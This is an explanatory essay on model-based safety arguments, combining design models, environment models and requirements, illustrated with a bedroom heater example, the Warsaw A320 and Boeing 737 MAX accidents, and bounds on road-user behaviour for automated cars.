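# Establishing safety from a verified design model and a model of the environment

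## The two kinds of model and the argument they form

A model-based safety argument aims to show that a technical system will not cause a particular kind of harm. It uses a design model and an environment model. The design model prescribes how the system must behave, such as when a railway signal must turn red or how soon a heater must cut out. The environment model, which some AI researchers call a world model, describes the part of the world in which the system acts, such as how quickly trains brake or how fast a room warms up. The engineer argues that the system as built matches the design model, that the world stays within the bounds of the environment model, and that a system and a world that fit these models cannot together produce the harm. Such arguments are familiar in aviation, railways and other fields where failures kill people, and some researchers want to extend them to general-purpose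 AI.

### When model and thing disagree

A design model is prescriptive and an environment model is descriptive, though the two can look alike on paper. A mismatch between a system and its design model is therefore a fault in the system. If a chip computes something other than its logic diagram prescribes, for example, the manufacturer scraps the chip and keeps the diagram. When the environment departs from its model, the fault is in the model. Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, is descriptive in the same way, so when a gas under high pressure departs from it, physicists conclude that the law holds only within limits.

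*What Good are Models?* (Lee and Sirjani, 2018) belongs to a line of work that distinguishes models in science from models in engineering by what each field values. Scientists value a model for matching the thing it describes, whereas engineers treat the model as the standard and value what they build for matching it. Philosophers call these opposite directions of fit. *Models in Engineering and Design* gives the examples of a bioengineering model called the "lung chip", which has to fit the target it represents, and a weekend cottage, which has to fit the architect's model of it.

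A statement can change from one kind to the other while its wording stays the same. On a simple processor of the late 1970s, a programmer could determine a routine's running time by adding up the known clock cycles of its instructions. That total was a specification, so a processor that took longer was faulty. On a modern processor, the memory system, pipeline and operating system make the running time vary, so the programmer analyses it and writes down an upper bound. If the routine overruns, the bound is wrong, though the chip may be working as its maker intended. Readers of "this routine finishes within 2 milliseconds" therefore need to know which kind of statement it is before they can decide whether to correct the processor or the bound.

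### Machine, environment and two moods

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a careful version of this distinction. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) call the hardware and software under construction the machine, and the part of the world it is meant to affect the environment. They sort statements about the environment by grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe what is true whatever the machine does, while optative statements describe what the machine should bring about. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from a later paper by the same pair, says that indicative statements describe the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine".

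Jackson and Zave use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier partway, and it then completes its turn and lets the visitor in. "Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push" is indicative, and observing two pushes in a row would refute it. "Entries never exceed payments" is optative, but once the turnstile is working, it is also a fact about the zoo. Jackson and Zave therefore mark the mood with a label outside the statement, IND or OPT, instead of relying on its wording.

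In the terms used above, indicative statements are descriptive and optative statements are prescriptive, as van Lamsweerde says in *From Worlds to Machines*. As a practical test, he adds that engineers can negotiate or weaken a prescriptive statement but not a descriptive one. Statements about how people behave are harder to classify. "Drivers stop at red lights" is prescriptive because it is a rule for drivers, but a traffic signal cannot enforce it. Van Lamsweerde calls such a statement an expectation. For the signal's designer, it is an assumption about the world. If a driver runs the light, the driver is at fault, but the safety argument that relies on the assumption still fails.

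The requirement itself also lies in the environment. Zave writes that where requirements are concerned the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, shows how a machine can still satisfy such a requirement, using the example of a lift that must stop level with a floor. The controller can only read a sensor and switch a motor; it cannot observe the car's position. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Predicting where the car will stop requires knowing the coasting distance, which is a fact about the winding gear, not the software.

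Jackson warns that such facts must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in service, because a new machine changes its surroundings. Changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

### The argument in one notation

Write B for the built system, D for its design model, W for the real world in which it operates, E for the environment model, and R for the safety requirement, a condition on the environment that must hold to avoid harm. The argument has three premises:

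1. Conformance: B conforms to D. Everything the built system can do is something D allows.
2. Environment: W stays within E. Everything the world can do around the system is something E allows.
3. Entailment: D and E together imply R, in symbols D, E ⊢ R.

Therefore B operating in W satisfies R.

To see that the conclusion follows, treat each letter as a set of histories, where a history is one complete course of events in the system and its surroundings. What can really happen is whatever both B and W permit, which is the overlap B ∩ W. Conformance places B inside D, and the environment premise places W inside E, so the overlap of B and W lies inside the overlap of D and E. Entailment places that inside R:

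B ∩ W ⊆ D ∩ E ⊆ R

If E allows for worse weather and worse drivers, the world is more likely to stay within it, but D ∩ E becomes larger and R becomes harder to derive. The environment premise requires E to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really occur and possibly some things that cannot. At the other extreme, D and E may contradict each other. Their overlap is then empty, and the empty set lies inside any R, so even a flawless proof would establish nothing. Van Lamsweerde therefore requires all the statements in the argument to be consistent with one another.

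The entailment premise is Zave and Jackson's formula with different letters. Jackson writes E, S ⊢ R, where S is the specification, a description of the machine's behaviour at its boundary with the environment. Here, D takes the place of S. (*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses D, S ⊢ R, where D is domain knowledge, which is E here.) Jackson explains that if the installed machine satisfies S, and if the environment has the properties in E, then the environment will exhibit R. Those two conditions are the argument's other two premises. Writing them out as premises makes it clear that someone has to show that they hold.

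Jackson specifies that the symbol means entailment rather than just implication, so R must follow from D and E with no other knowledge of the environment. The implication "if D and E hold, then R holds" might be true only because of an unstated fact about the world. It would then be another claim about the environment and would need its own evidence.

### A heater that fails in three ways

As an example, an electric heater with a thermostat warms a small bedroom where a baby sleeps. The requirement R is that the air in the room never exceeds 28 °C. The figures are illustrative.

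D prescribes that the heater gives out at most 500 watts, cuts its power within 30 seconds of the air at its sensor reaching 25 °C, and stays off until that air has cooled to 20 °C. E describes the room. The room is cooler than 25 °C when someone first switches the heater on, and no air in it is more than 1 °C warmer than the air at the sensor. Heating at 500 watts warms the air by at most 1 °C a minute, and after the power goes off the air warms by at most 1 °C more.

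When the air at the sensor reaches 25 °C, the warmest air in the room is at most 26 °C. Thirty more seconds of heating add at most 0.5 °C, and the heat left in the element adds at most 1 °C. The peak is therefore at most 27.5 °C, half a degree below the limit in R, so D and E entail R.

If the relay contacts weld together, the power stays on past 25 °C. The room then overheats because B no longer conforms to D, and someone has to repair the heater. Both models are as good as they were, and the derivation is still valid.

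Suppose instead that the heater works correctly, but a parent hangs a curtain over the sensor and a draught behind it keeps the air there 5 °C cooler than the rest of the room. The warmest air is already at 30 °C when the sensor reaches its cut-off point, and it may reach 31.5 °C. A technician who tests the heater against D will find no fault, because the error is in E. Once E is corrected, the derivation fails, so the design or the conditions of use will probably have to change as well.

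Entailment can fail even when the system and its environment both match their models. If D had put the cut-off at 27 °C, a heater that matched D could still bring the air to 29.5 °C in a room that matched its own model. The mistake would be in the reasoning, so testing the heater against D would never reveal it. Godfrey and colleagues list three remedies for a failed derivation: demanding more of the system, assuming more about the world, or weakening the requirement. Assuming more is the easiest on paper and deserves suspicion for that reason, since each added assumption must then hold in the world.

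R can still be true when a premise is false, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. If the relay sticks open, the heater never comes on and B violates D, but R still holds because the air stays below 28 °C. The baby may be dangerously cold, which R does not cover. Harm can therefore occur even when all three premises and the conclusion are true, if R leaves out a way of being harmed.

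### How far proof reaches

Entailment is the only one of the three premises that relates models to each other. D, E and R are descriptions, so if they are worded precisely enough, a person or a program can prove that D and E together imply R. Calculations like those above are enough for the heater, but larger systems need more elaborate methods. B and W are physical things, a heater and a bedroom, so people have to inspect, test and measure them to learn anything about them. Godfrey and colleagues likewise distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which is empirical work.

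The phrase "formally verified software" can obscure this line. John Rushby of SRI notes that formal verification shows one formal model, typically of an implementation, to be consistent with another, typically of a specification. Other evidence must show that the first model matches the real implementation, the second captures what people meant, the verified version is the one in use, and the proof tools are sound. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, is more hopeful about conformance. He holds that checking a program against a precise specification is entirely objective and could conceivably be automated, provided we know all the properties of the program and of the computer that runs it. That condition is partly about a physical object, the computer, although for digital hardware it is often nearly met because manufacturers go to great lengths to meet it.

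Jackson observes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and that even its terms need an informal rule for recognising what they refer to. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson concludes that a claim about whether a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between the formal terms and the world. Uncertainty about the premises also limits confidence in the argument. If, for example, there is a 1% chance that conformance fails and a 5% chance that the environment premise fails, a perfect proof of entailment still leaves up to a 6% chance that the argument is unsound.

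Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident at Warsaw airport, involving an Airbus A320 landing in rain, may have come from the false assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a wet runway the wheels can slide without turning. The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are harder to classify. According to Rushby at SRI, a faulty sensor of the angle at which air meets the wing led an automatic function to push the nose down, and as far as anyone knew the software met its requirements. If so, the software's conformance was not the problem. Without a written E, nobody can tell whether the environment premise failed because the engineers assumed the sensor was accurate, or entailment failed because they allowed for a faulty one.

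### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Engineers call these checks verification and validation. Verification is checking one description or artefact against another, especially the built system against its design model. Validation is checking that the requirements and the environment model are right about the world and the intended use. Easterbrook divides verification into entailment and the program's conformance to its specification. For validation, he asks whether the engineers have found all the relevant properties of the environment and whether they have found all the relevant requirements.

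His question about requirements is the same one raised by the cold bedroom, and the three premises assume it has been answered. Engineers approach it by looking for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system and its environment that can lead to harm, such as a baby asleep in an overheated room, and a safety requirement typically rules one out. Engineers also have to repeat validation when a system moves to a new setting. Easterbrook describes a password lock that works in an office, where people keep their passwords to themselves. The same lock, with the same specification, fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

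An assurance case combines all of this in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim, such as safety in a given use. Rushby at SRI describes it as a tree whose leaves hold evidence about the system and whose inner parts hold reasoning from that evidence. He would judge the leaves by whether we have good grounds to believe them, and the reasoning by logic. For the heater, the leaves would include tests of the relay and temperature readings from real bedrooms. The proof that D and E entail R would also be a leaf, since a reader of the case still needs grounds to trust the person or tool that checked it.

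## Stating the safety claim and separating system from environment

The heater's 28 °C limit was given in the problem. On a real project, engineers first have to find out which harms are possible, write a requirement R that rules them out, and decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises in eight steps how engineers of critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, do this work.

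### The eight steps

1. The engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot, this means the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the people and other systems around it, and the sensors, including how and how often they fail. The description is E, which the environment premise is about.
2. They write system requirements, which state the effects the system should have on that environment, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within some range. These give the system its purpose. They supply no premise, but nobody can look for hazards without them.
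3. They carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the system requirements together could lead to harm. One example is the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it. The results determine what R has to rule out.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. Together these make up R.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that R eliminates or mitigates every hazard. This is the protection against an R that leaves out a harm, as the heater's did with the cold bedroom.
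6. They write a system specification, which states how the system is to work. This is D.
7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements. For the specification this means entailment, and for the implementation it means conformance.
8. They assemble the assurance case, which has to support all three premises and the choice of R.

The list has no separate step for testing E against the world, although choosing and testing its bounds is a large task. Someone may find an error in E during hazard analysis or requirements validation by asking what else the environment could do. If nobody asks, the later steps can all succeed despite the error.

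Engineers rarely go through the steps only once. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that adds a fire suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics bay. That system can itself fail, so the team has new hazards to analyse. Similarly, a programmer who notices a dangerous circumstance while writing code reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a safety requirement and validate the whole set of requirements again.

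### Why safety requirements are about the environment

Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. A wrong number in an autopilot's memory does no harm until a control surface moves and the aircraft dives, so R must refer to the aircraft's motion. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately, assessing it instead as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Careful coding and testing are worth demanding in any system, but without a stated environment they cannot show that the system is safe.

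Safety requirements usually include a rate. Civil aviation engineers might require that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, or that its probability is below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The two wordings are close. If 1,000 aircraft each fly for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures is 0.06, or about a 6% chance of seeing even one. (The fleet size and hours are illustrative.)

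How much risk people will tolerate is a social and political question. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that human drivers initiate. They also separate the failure rate from the engineers' confidence in it. An engineer who is 95% confident in a claimed rate should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, however small the rate is.

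### Why hazard analysis comes before the detailed models

E cannot include every fact about the world, so engineers use the list of hazards to decide which ones it needs. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The controller cannot detect that the driver wants to leave, so it releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But starting the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the brake could come off when the driver does not intend to move.

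Van Lamsweerde recommends starting from the failure of an assumption. The engineer takes an assumption, such as "the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator", and looks for conditions that would make it false. The engineer then looks for the causes of those conditions, continuing until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. This search would quickly turn up air conditioning, which an engineer listing facts about handbrakes would probably leave out.

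Hazard analysis is still the third step, because the analysts first need a rough description of the surroundings and the system's purpose. D and the detailed version of E come after it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against writing safety requirements directly into an executable prototype, because this raises implementation questions too early.

### What the boundary decides

Engineers specify how the system must behave and describe how its environment behaves. They have some freedom in choosing what to include in the system, and that choice determines who or what is at fault when something goes wrong.

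A trained operator can be treated as part of the system or part of the environment. If a pilot is part of the system, D prescribes what the pilot must do after a failure and how soon, and training and written procedures are used to make the pilot conform. But Godfrey and colleagues warn that people will not always behave as specified, so the designers know that the conformance premise will sometimes fail. If the pilot is part of the environment, E describes how pilots actually react, including slow and confused reactions, and the derivation has to hold for all of these reactions.

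Other road users normally belong in E, because a traffic signal cannot make drivers obey it. Godfrey and colleagues show how the signal's designers could move the boundary between system and environment. With steel walls that rise on red, or radio control of the cars, the system itself would stop the cars, so the designers would no longer have to assume that drivers obey the law. They would still have to assume working hardware and a power supply.

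Maintenance raises the same choice. Worn tyres reduce an aircraft's grip whether the tyres belong to the system or the environment. If D prescribes a minimum tread depth, a worn tyre is a fault that the operator must correct. If tyres belong to the environment, E has to allow for worn ones, and the landing distance has to be long enough for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing the system boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm alone. People and organisations also help to deliver the service, and a faulty software update can stop it just as a faulty component can. Much of the guidance on human behaviour assumes trained operators, but members of the public adapt to a system and use it in ways its designers never intended. With a wider boundary, engineers have more to prescribe and verify and less to assume.

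### Four kinds of quantity

*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) relates software to its environment through four kinds of quantity. Monitored quantities (m) are things in the environment that the system should measure, such as a temperature. Sensors turn them into input quantities (i), the values in the computer's input registers. The software produces output quantities (o), the values in its output registers, and actuators turn these into changes in controlled quantities (c), the things in the environment that the system should influence. Each letter stands for a complete history of values over time, so the model can express delays.

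Five relations connect these quantities:

- NAT gives the combinations of m and c that nature and existing equipment allow.
- REQ gives the values of c that the system should permit for each m.
- IN gives the values of i that the sensors can produce for each m.
- SOF gives the values of o that the software can produce for each i.
- OUT gives the values of c that the actuators can produce for each o.

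The software is acceptable if, for every m, i, o and c, the following implication holds:

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

Parnas and Madey also write this as NAT ∩ (IN · SOF · OUT) ⊆ REQ, where the dots chain the three relations from sensor to actuator. This has the same form as D ∩ E ⊆ R. If an engineer chooses the sensors and actuators, the whole chain belongs to D and NAT belongs to E. A programmer who has to work with existing devices can design only SOF, so IN and OUT belong to E as well.

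The bedroom heater shows why the programmer needs the model as well as D. D requires the power to go off within 30 seconds of the air at the sensor reaching 25 °C. Suppose that the input register can differ from the air temperature by 0.5 °C and lag behind it by 10 seconds, and that the relay can take 15 seconds to open. That leaves the software 5 of the 30 seconds. The software also cannot wait for a reading of 25 °C, because the register may show 24.5 °C when the air is at 25 °C. The programmer's specification must therefore be "switch the output off within 5 seconds of the register reaching 24.5 °C". Both figures depend on the devices, so the programmer could not derive them from D alone.

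If a sensor breaks, IN no longer holds. The left side of the implication is then false, so the implication is true whatever the software does. Parnas and Madey accept this, because software cannot be expected to meet its normal requirements with broken devices. They suggest adding "fail-soft" specifications, in which a weaker IN allows for the broken sensor and a weaker REQ states what should still happen. The software must satisfy both these and the normal specification.

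NAT needs similar care. Parnas and Madey allow designers to assume that monitored values outside NAT will never occur. If NAT rules out conditions that can occur, software judged acceptable may therefore be dangerous in use.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Textbooks often use a simplified version of the accident to show how software can meet its specification and still fail. Easterbrook sets it out as follows:

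- Requirement: reverse thrust is enabled only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- Environment: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The requirement follows from the other statements, so the entailment is valid. However, the last environment statement is false when the tyres aquaplane, or slide on a layer of water. Software that obeys its specification then keeps reverse thrust off when the pilots need it. If an engineer corrects the statement to allow for aquaplaning, the specification no longer guarantees reverse thrust on landing.

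The phrase "if and only if" also combines two claims that matter for different hazards. The first, "if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on the runway", is needed to rule out reverse thrust in flight. The second, "if the aircraft is moving on the runway, the wheels are turning", is needed to rule out a landing without reverse thrust. Only the second was false at Warsaw. The accident did not violate the requirement as Easterbrook words it, because that requirement covers only reverse thrust in flight. A complete R would also require reverse thrust to be available whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway.

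The real aircraft had more complicated logic, which is described in Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Reverse thrust required the shock absorbers on both main landing gears to be compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg, and did not depend on the wheel signals. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft, could extend under the same condition or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg, so the two shock absorbers had to carry at least 21% of its weight, evenly shared. At high speed the wings were still carrying too much of the weight for the shock absorbers to reach that load.

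The flight recorder data show how long this took:

| Seconds after first touch | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
| 4 | 1,110 m | 164 knots | Crew select reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear touches |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| About 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes begin to work |
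| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway without the delay in braking. Once braking began, it slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 170 knots takes about 1,820 metres, so full braking from the first touch would have stopped it about 2,590 metres along the runway, with 210 metres left. This is probably optimistic, because tyres have little grip while the wings still carry most of the weight.

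The Commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers operated once their conditions were met, so the aircraft appears to have conformed to its design. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. After being warned of windshear (a sudden change in the wind), the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind was 18 knots at first touch, above the operating limit of 10. The pilot also banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear landed first. The Commission added that design features had limited the use of the brakes and that the operations manual gave too little information about the longer landing distance.

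If the crew are part of the system, they departed from D by landing in too strong a tailwind. If they are part of the environment, E included the false assumption that no crew would do so. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the official report and concluded that its list of causes omitted some fundamental factors in the body of the text.

The crew could not override the logic. The Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would help in another landing like this one, but it could also let a pilot deploy reverse thrust in flight, which the logic was meant to prevent.

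### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down in response to a false reading of the angle of attack, the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. One was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

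Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS operating when it should not, but relied on the pilots to recognise the problem and respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing graded the hazard as "Major", well below "catastrophic", and the Indonesian investigators found that the crew's response to repeated MCAS activations was inconsistent with that grade.

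The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB said FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses but did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. In the accidents, the alerts and indications together did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Aerospace America reports that Boeing's original tests had not considered all the alerts a crew might face.

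The assumed pilot response was a written statement about the environment, and it was false. It also affected the design, because assuming a quick response made the hazard look less serious and seem to need less protection. Bloomfield and Rushby give "no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure" as an example of a safety requirement for civil aircraft. If Boeing had graded the hazard as catastrophic, that requirement would have counted against relying on one sensor.

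In Parnas and Madey's model, a broken angle-of-attack sensor violates the normal IN relation, so the ordinary specification requires nothing of the software in that case. A fail-soft specification could have added the missing requirement that one faulty sensor must not lead to repeated nose-down commands. To meet it, the designers would probably have had to compare two or more sensors or limit how far MCAS could move the nose.

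### The claim about the aviation record

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the seventh step in their process. According to them, investigators have attributed all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, the fifth step, sometimes together with errors in earlier steps or in the organisations involved. They cite the 737 MAX as an extreme example. They therefore consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process, and criticise a proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI for not addressing these parts explicitly.

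If the claim is right, it is all the more surprising because aviation's verification methods are fairly elementary. Engineers mostly use code review, automated analysis of the source code and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to apply them. The record gives no reason to verify less, since errors in requirements may stand out because aviation works so hard to remove errors in code.

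Bloomfield and Rushby do not list the accidents behind the claim, and the official reports do not use their classification. The Warsaw inquiry named the crew's decisions as the cause. For Lion Air, HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* describes a report that faulted the pilots and maintenance as well as the design. There was also a conformance failure in the hardware, because a sensor that gives false readings no longer matches its own design. One can still trace both accidents to requirements by arguing that the designers should have allowed for wet runways, false sensor readings and slow pilots.

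Qantas Flight 72 is a harder test. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously, but nobody died. Australian investigators found that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had sent false spikes in its angle-of-attack data, and that an algorithm in the flight control computers could not handle spikes separated by a particular interval. They treated this as a limitation of the algorithm's design, not as a coding error.

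The classification again depends on where the boundary is drawn. For the maker of the air-data unit, the unit failed to conform to its design, while for the designers of the flight control computers, it was part of the environment, and they had not allowed for that pattern of false data. If verification means only checking code against its specification, Bloomfield and Rushby's claim holds. But their seventh step also includes showing that the specification satisfies the safety requirements. By that definition, Flight 72 looks like a failure of verification, because the algorithm's specification allowed an uncommanded pitch-down, which is their own example of a hazard.

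## Writing the environment model and testing it against the world

Omissions like the one behind Qantas Flight 72 are hard to spot because nothing in a model shows what is missing from it. The people who write an environment model have to decide what to include and how much variation to allow, and then find out whether the real world stays within the model.

### What the model has to contain

Consider an automated car that drives through a town among other traffic. R is that it never hits the car ahead or a pedestrian. E has to cover at least the following:

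- Physics, such as how much grip the tyres have on a wet road.
- Other agents, such as how hard the car ahead may brake and how fast a pedestrian may step out.
- Sensor error, such as how far a radar's distance reading can be from the true distance, and how often the radar misses an object altogether.
- Component failures, such as how often a camera or a power supply fails, and whether they can fail together.
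- Operators, such as how long the person behind the wheel takes to respond to a request to take over.
- Changes in people's behaviour once the system is in service.

Physics is usually the easiest part to bound, because friction does not depend on anyone's intentions. Failure rates are harder to bound than they look, because estimates of them often assume that failures are independent. Suppose the car has a camera and a radar, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, so an engineer might write E to exclude that case. But wet snow can cover both sensors at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) analyze the same problem for separately written versions of a program in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If both sensors actually fail together once in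 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies, engineers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

Changes in behaviour are the hardest to bound in advance. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, they may step out more often and with less warning. Recordings of pedestrians among human drivers cannot show how large this effect will be.

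Each bound also holds only under certain conditions. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, recommend writing every constraint next to its assumptions. Their example is an electric aircraft descending to a landing pad at a constant angle. It can hold the angle only if the angle is within a certain range, the battery has enough charge and the crosswind is light enough. The landing site requires a minimum angle to keep aircraft clear of a neighbouring pad, but only in normal operation. The aircraft's capabilities set another range, which depends on its payload and the site's elevation.

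Suppose, for illustration, that these limits are 4 to 12 degrees, more than 6 degrees, and less than 10 degrees. The usable range is then 6 to 10 degrees, and it depends on all five assumptions: battery, crosswind, normal operation, payload and elevation. If an emergency brings the backup pad into use, the aircraft has to descend more steeply. An engineer who had written down only "6 to 10 degrees" would have no warning that the range no longer applied.

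### A prediction, a distribution or a set

An engineer can describe the car ahead in several forms. A single prediction gives the one thing it will do, such as carry on at 50 km/h. A probability distribution gives the chance of each possibility, such as one chance in 10,000 that it brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) in the next minute. A set gives everything the car may do, without saying how likely any of it is. "It never brakes harder than 10 m/s²" describes a set. (A car braking at 10 m/s² loses 36 km/h of speed every second.)

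A model's predictions can be right nearly all the time and still be useless for safety if they miss the rare events that cause harm. For example, a model that always predicts that a car will carry on as it is would be correct for most minutes of driving but would never predict a crash.

A distribution includes the exceptions, and engineers need one whenever R is a rate, such as one failure in a billion hours. But the rate of harm depends on the rarest events, which have the fewest observations. A curve fitted to ordinary driving may be accurate for gentle braking and wrong by a factor of 100 for emergency stops.

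A set fits the argument D ∩ E ⊆ R directly, since a history either belongs to E or does not. In practice engineers often combine a set with an estimate of how often the world leaves it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe this method for assumptions about component failures. Let A be the event that the assumption holds. If engineers treat every violation as a failure, then:

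P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) + P(not A)

If the system conforms to D, and D and E entail R, the first term on the right is zero and all the risk comes from the world violating E. A target of one failure in a billion hours then allows at most one violation in a billion hours, unless the engineers can show that most violations do no harm.

### How wide to set the bounds

For the argument to hold, E must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. It need not be exact, and nobody can write an exact model. For a bedroom, such a model would have to include the furniture and the draught under the door, and it would become false as soon as someone moved a chair. The only assumption in the earlier model of the heater's bedroom was that 500 watts warms the air by at most 1 °C a minute. That assumption can be true of thousands of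 different bedrooms, and it is easier to support because the engineer has to show only that no room warms faster, not how each room warms.

A wider bound requires a more restricted design. The heater's derivation allowed for a difference of 1 °C between the air at the sensor and the warmest air in the room, and for another 1.5 °C of warming after the sensor reached the cut-off point. To keep the room at or below 28 °C, the cut-off can therefore be no higher than 26.5 °C minus the largest difference that E allows. A difference of 1 °C permits a cut-off of 25.5 °C. The curtain over the sensor made a difference of 5 °C, so allowing for it lowers the cut-off to 21.5 °C. If E allowed 12 °C, for a sensor buried in bedding against an outside wall, the cut-off would be 14.5 °C. The heater would then be safe in every room that E allows, but in an ordinary bedroom it would stop before any of the air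 passed 17 °C. Parents would buy a different heater, perhaps one that had no safety argument.

A narrow bound makes the proof easy but may make it irrelevant. If the air in E is the same temperature everywhere in the room, the derivation is valid but does not apply to any real bedroom.

### Bounds set by agreement

For road traffic, engineers have tried to settle part of this question by agreement. IEEE 2846, an automated driving standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider as a minimum. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) started from what human drivers do. Drivers following another car do not usually plan for the hardest braking theoretically possible, and drivers passing a pedestrian do not expect a sudden sideways jump into the road.

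The standard therefore deals with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It covers a series of common situations, including following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian and crossing a junction with a hidden view. For each road user in each situation, it requires a bound on every aspect of their motion that could make a collision more likely. When the automated car is following another, the only such aspect is how hard the car ahead brakes. When it is driving alongside another road user, these aspects include that road user's sideways speed and acceleration.

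The standard lists these quantities but does not set their values. The slides cite a German regulation that lets developers assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping counts any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. According to IEEE, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the time.

A calculation shows why engineers want an agreed limit on how fast pedestrians are assumed to move. Suppose a car passes 2 metres from someone on the pavement, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 8 m/s² (illustrative figures). It must stop before that person could reach its path. In the research that the working group reviewed, pedestrians at one kind of crossing averaged 1.5 metres per second. At that speed the person needs 1.33 seconds, which leaves 0.83 seconds for braking, so the car may travel at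 up to 24 km/h. The same review gives 4 metres per second as a maximum for jogging. At that speed the person would reach the car's path in half a second, before the car had begun to brake, so no speed would be safe for passing a pedestrian at this distance. The highest figure in the review, 12.4 metres per second for a person running across a junction, is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters.

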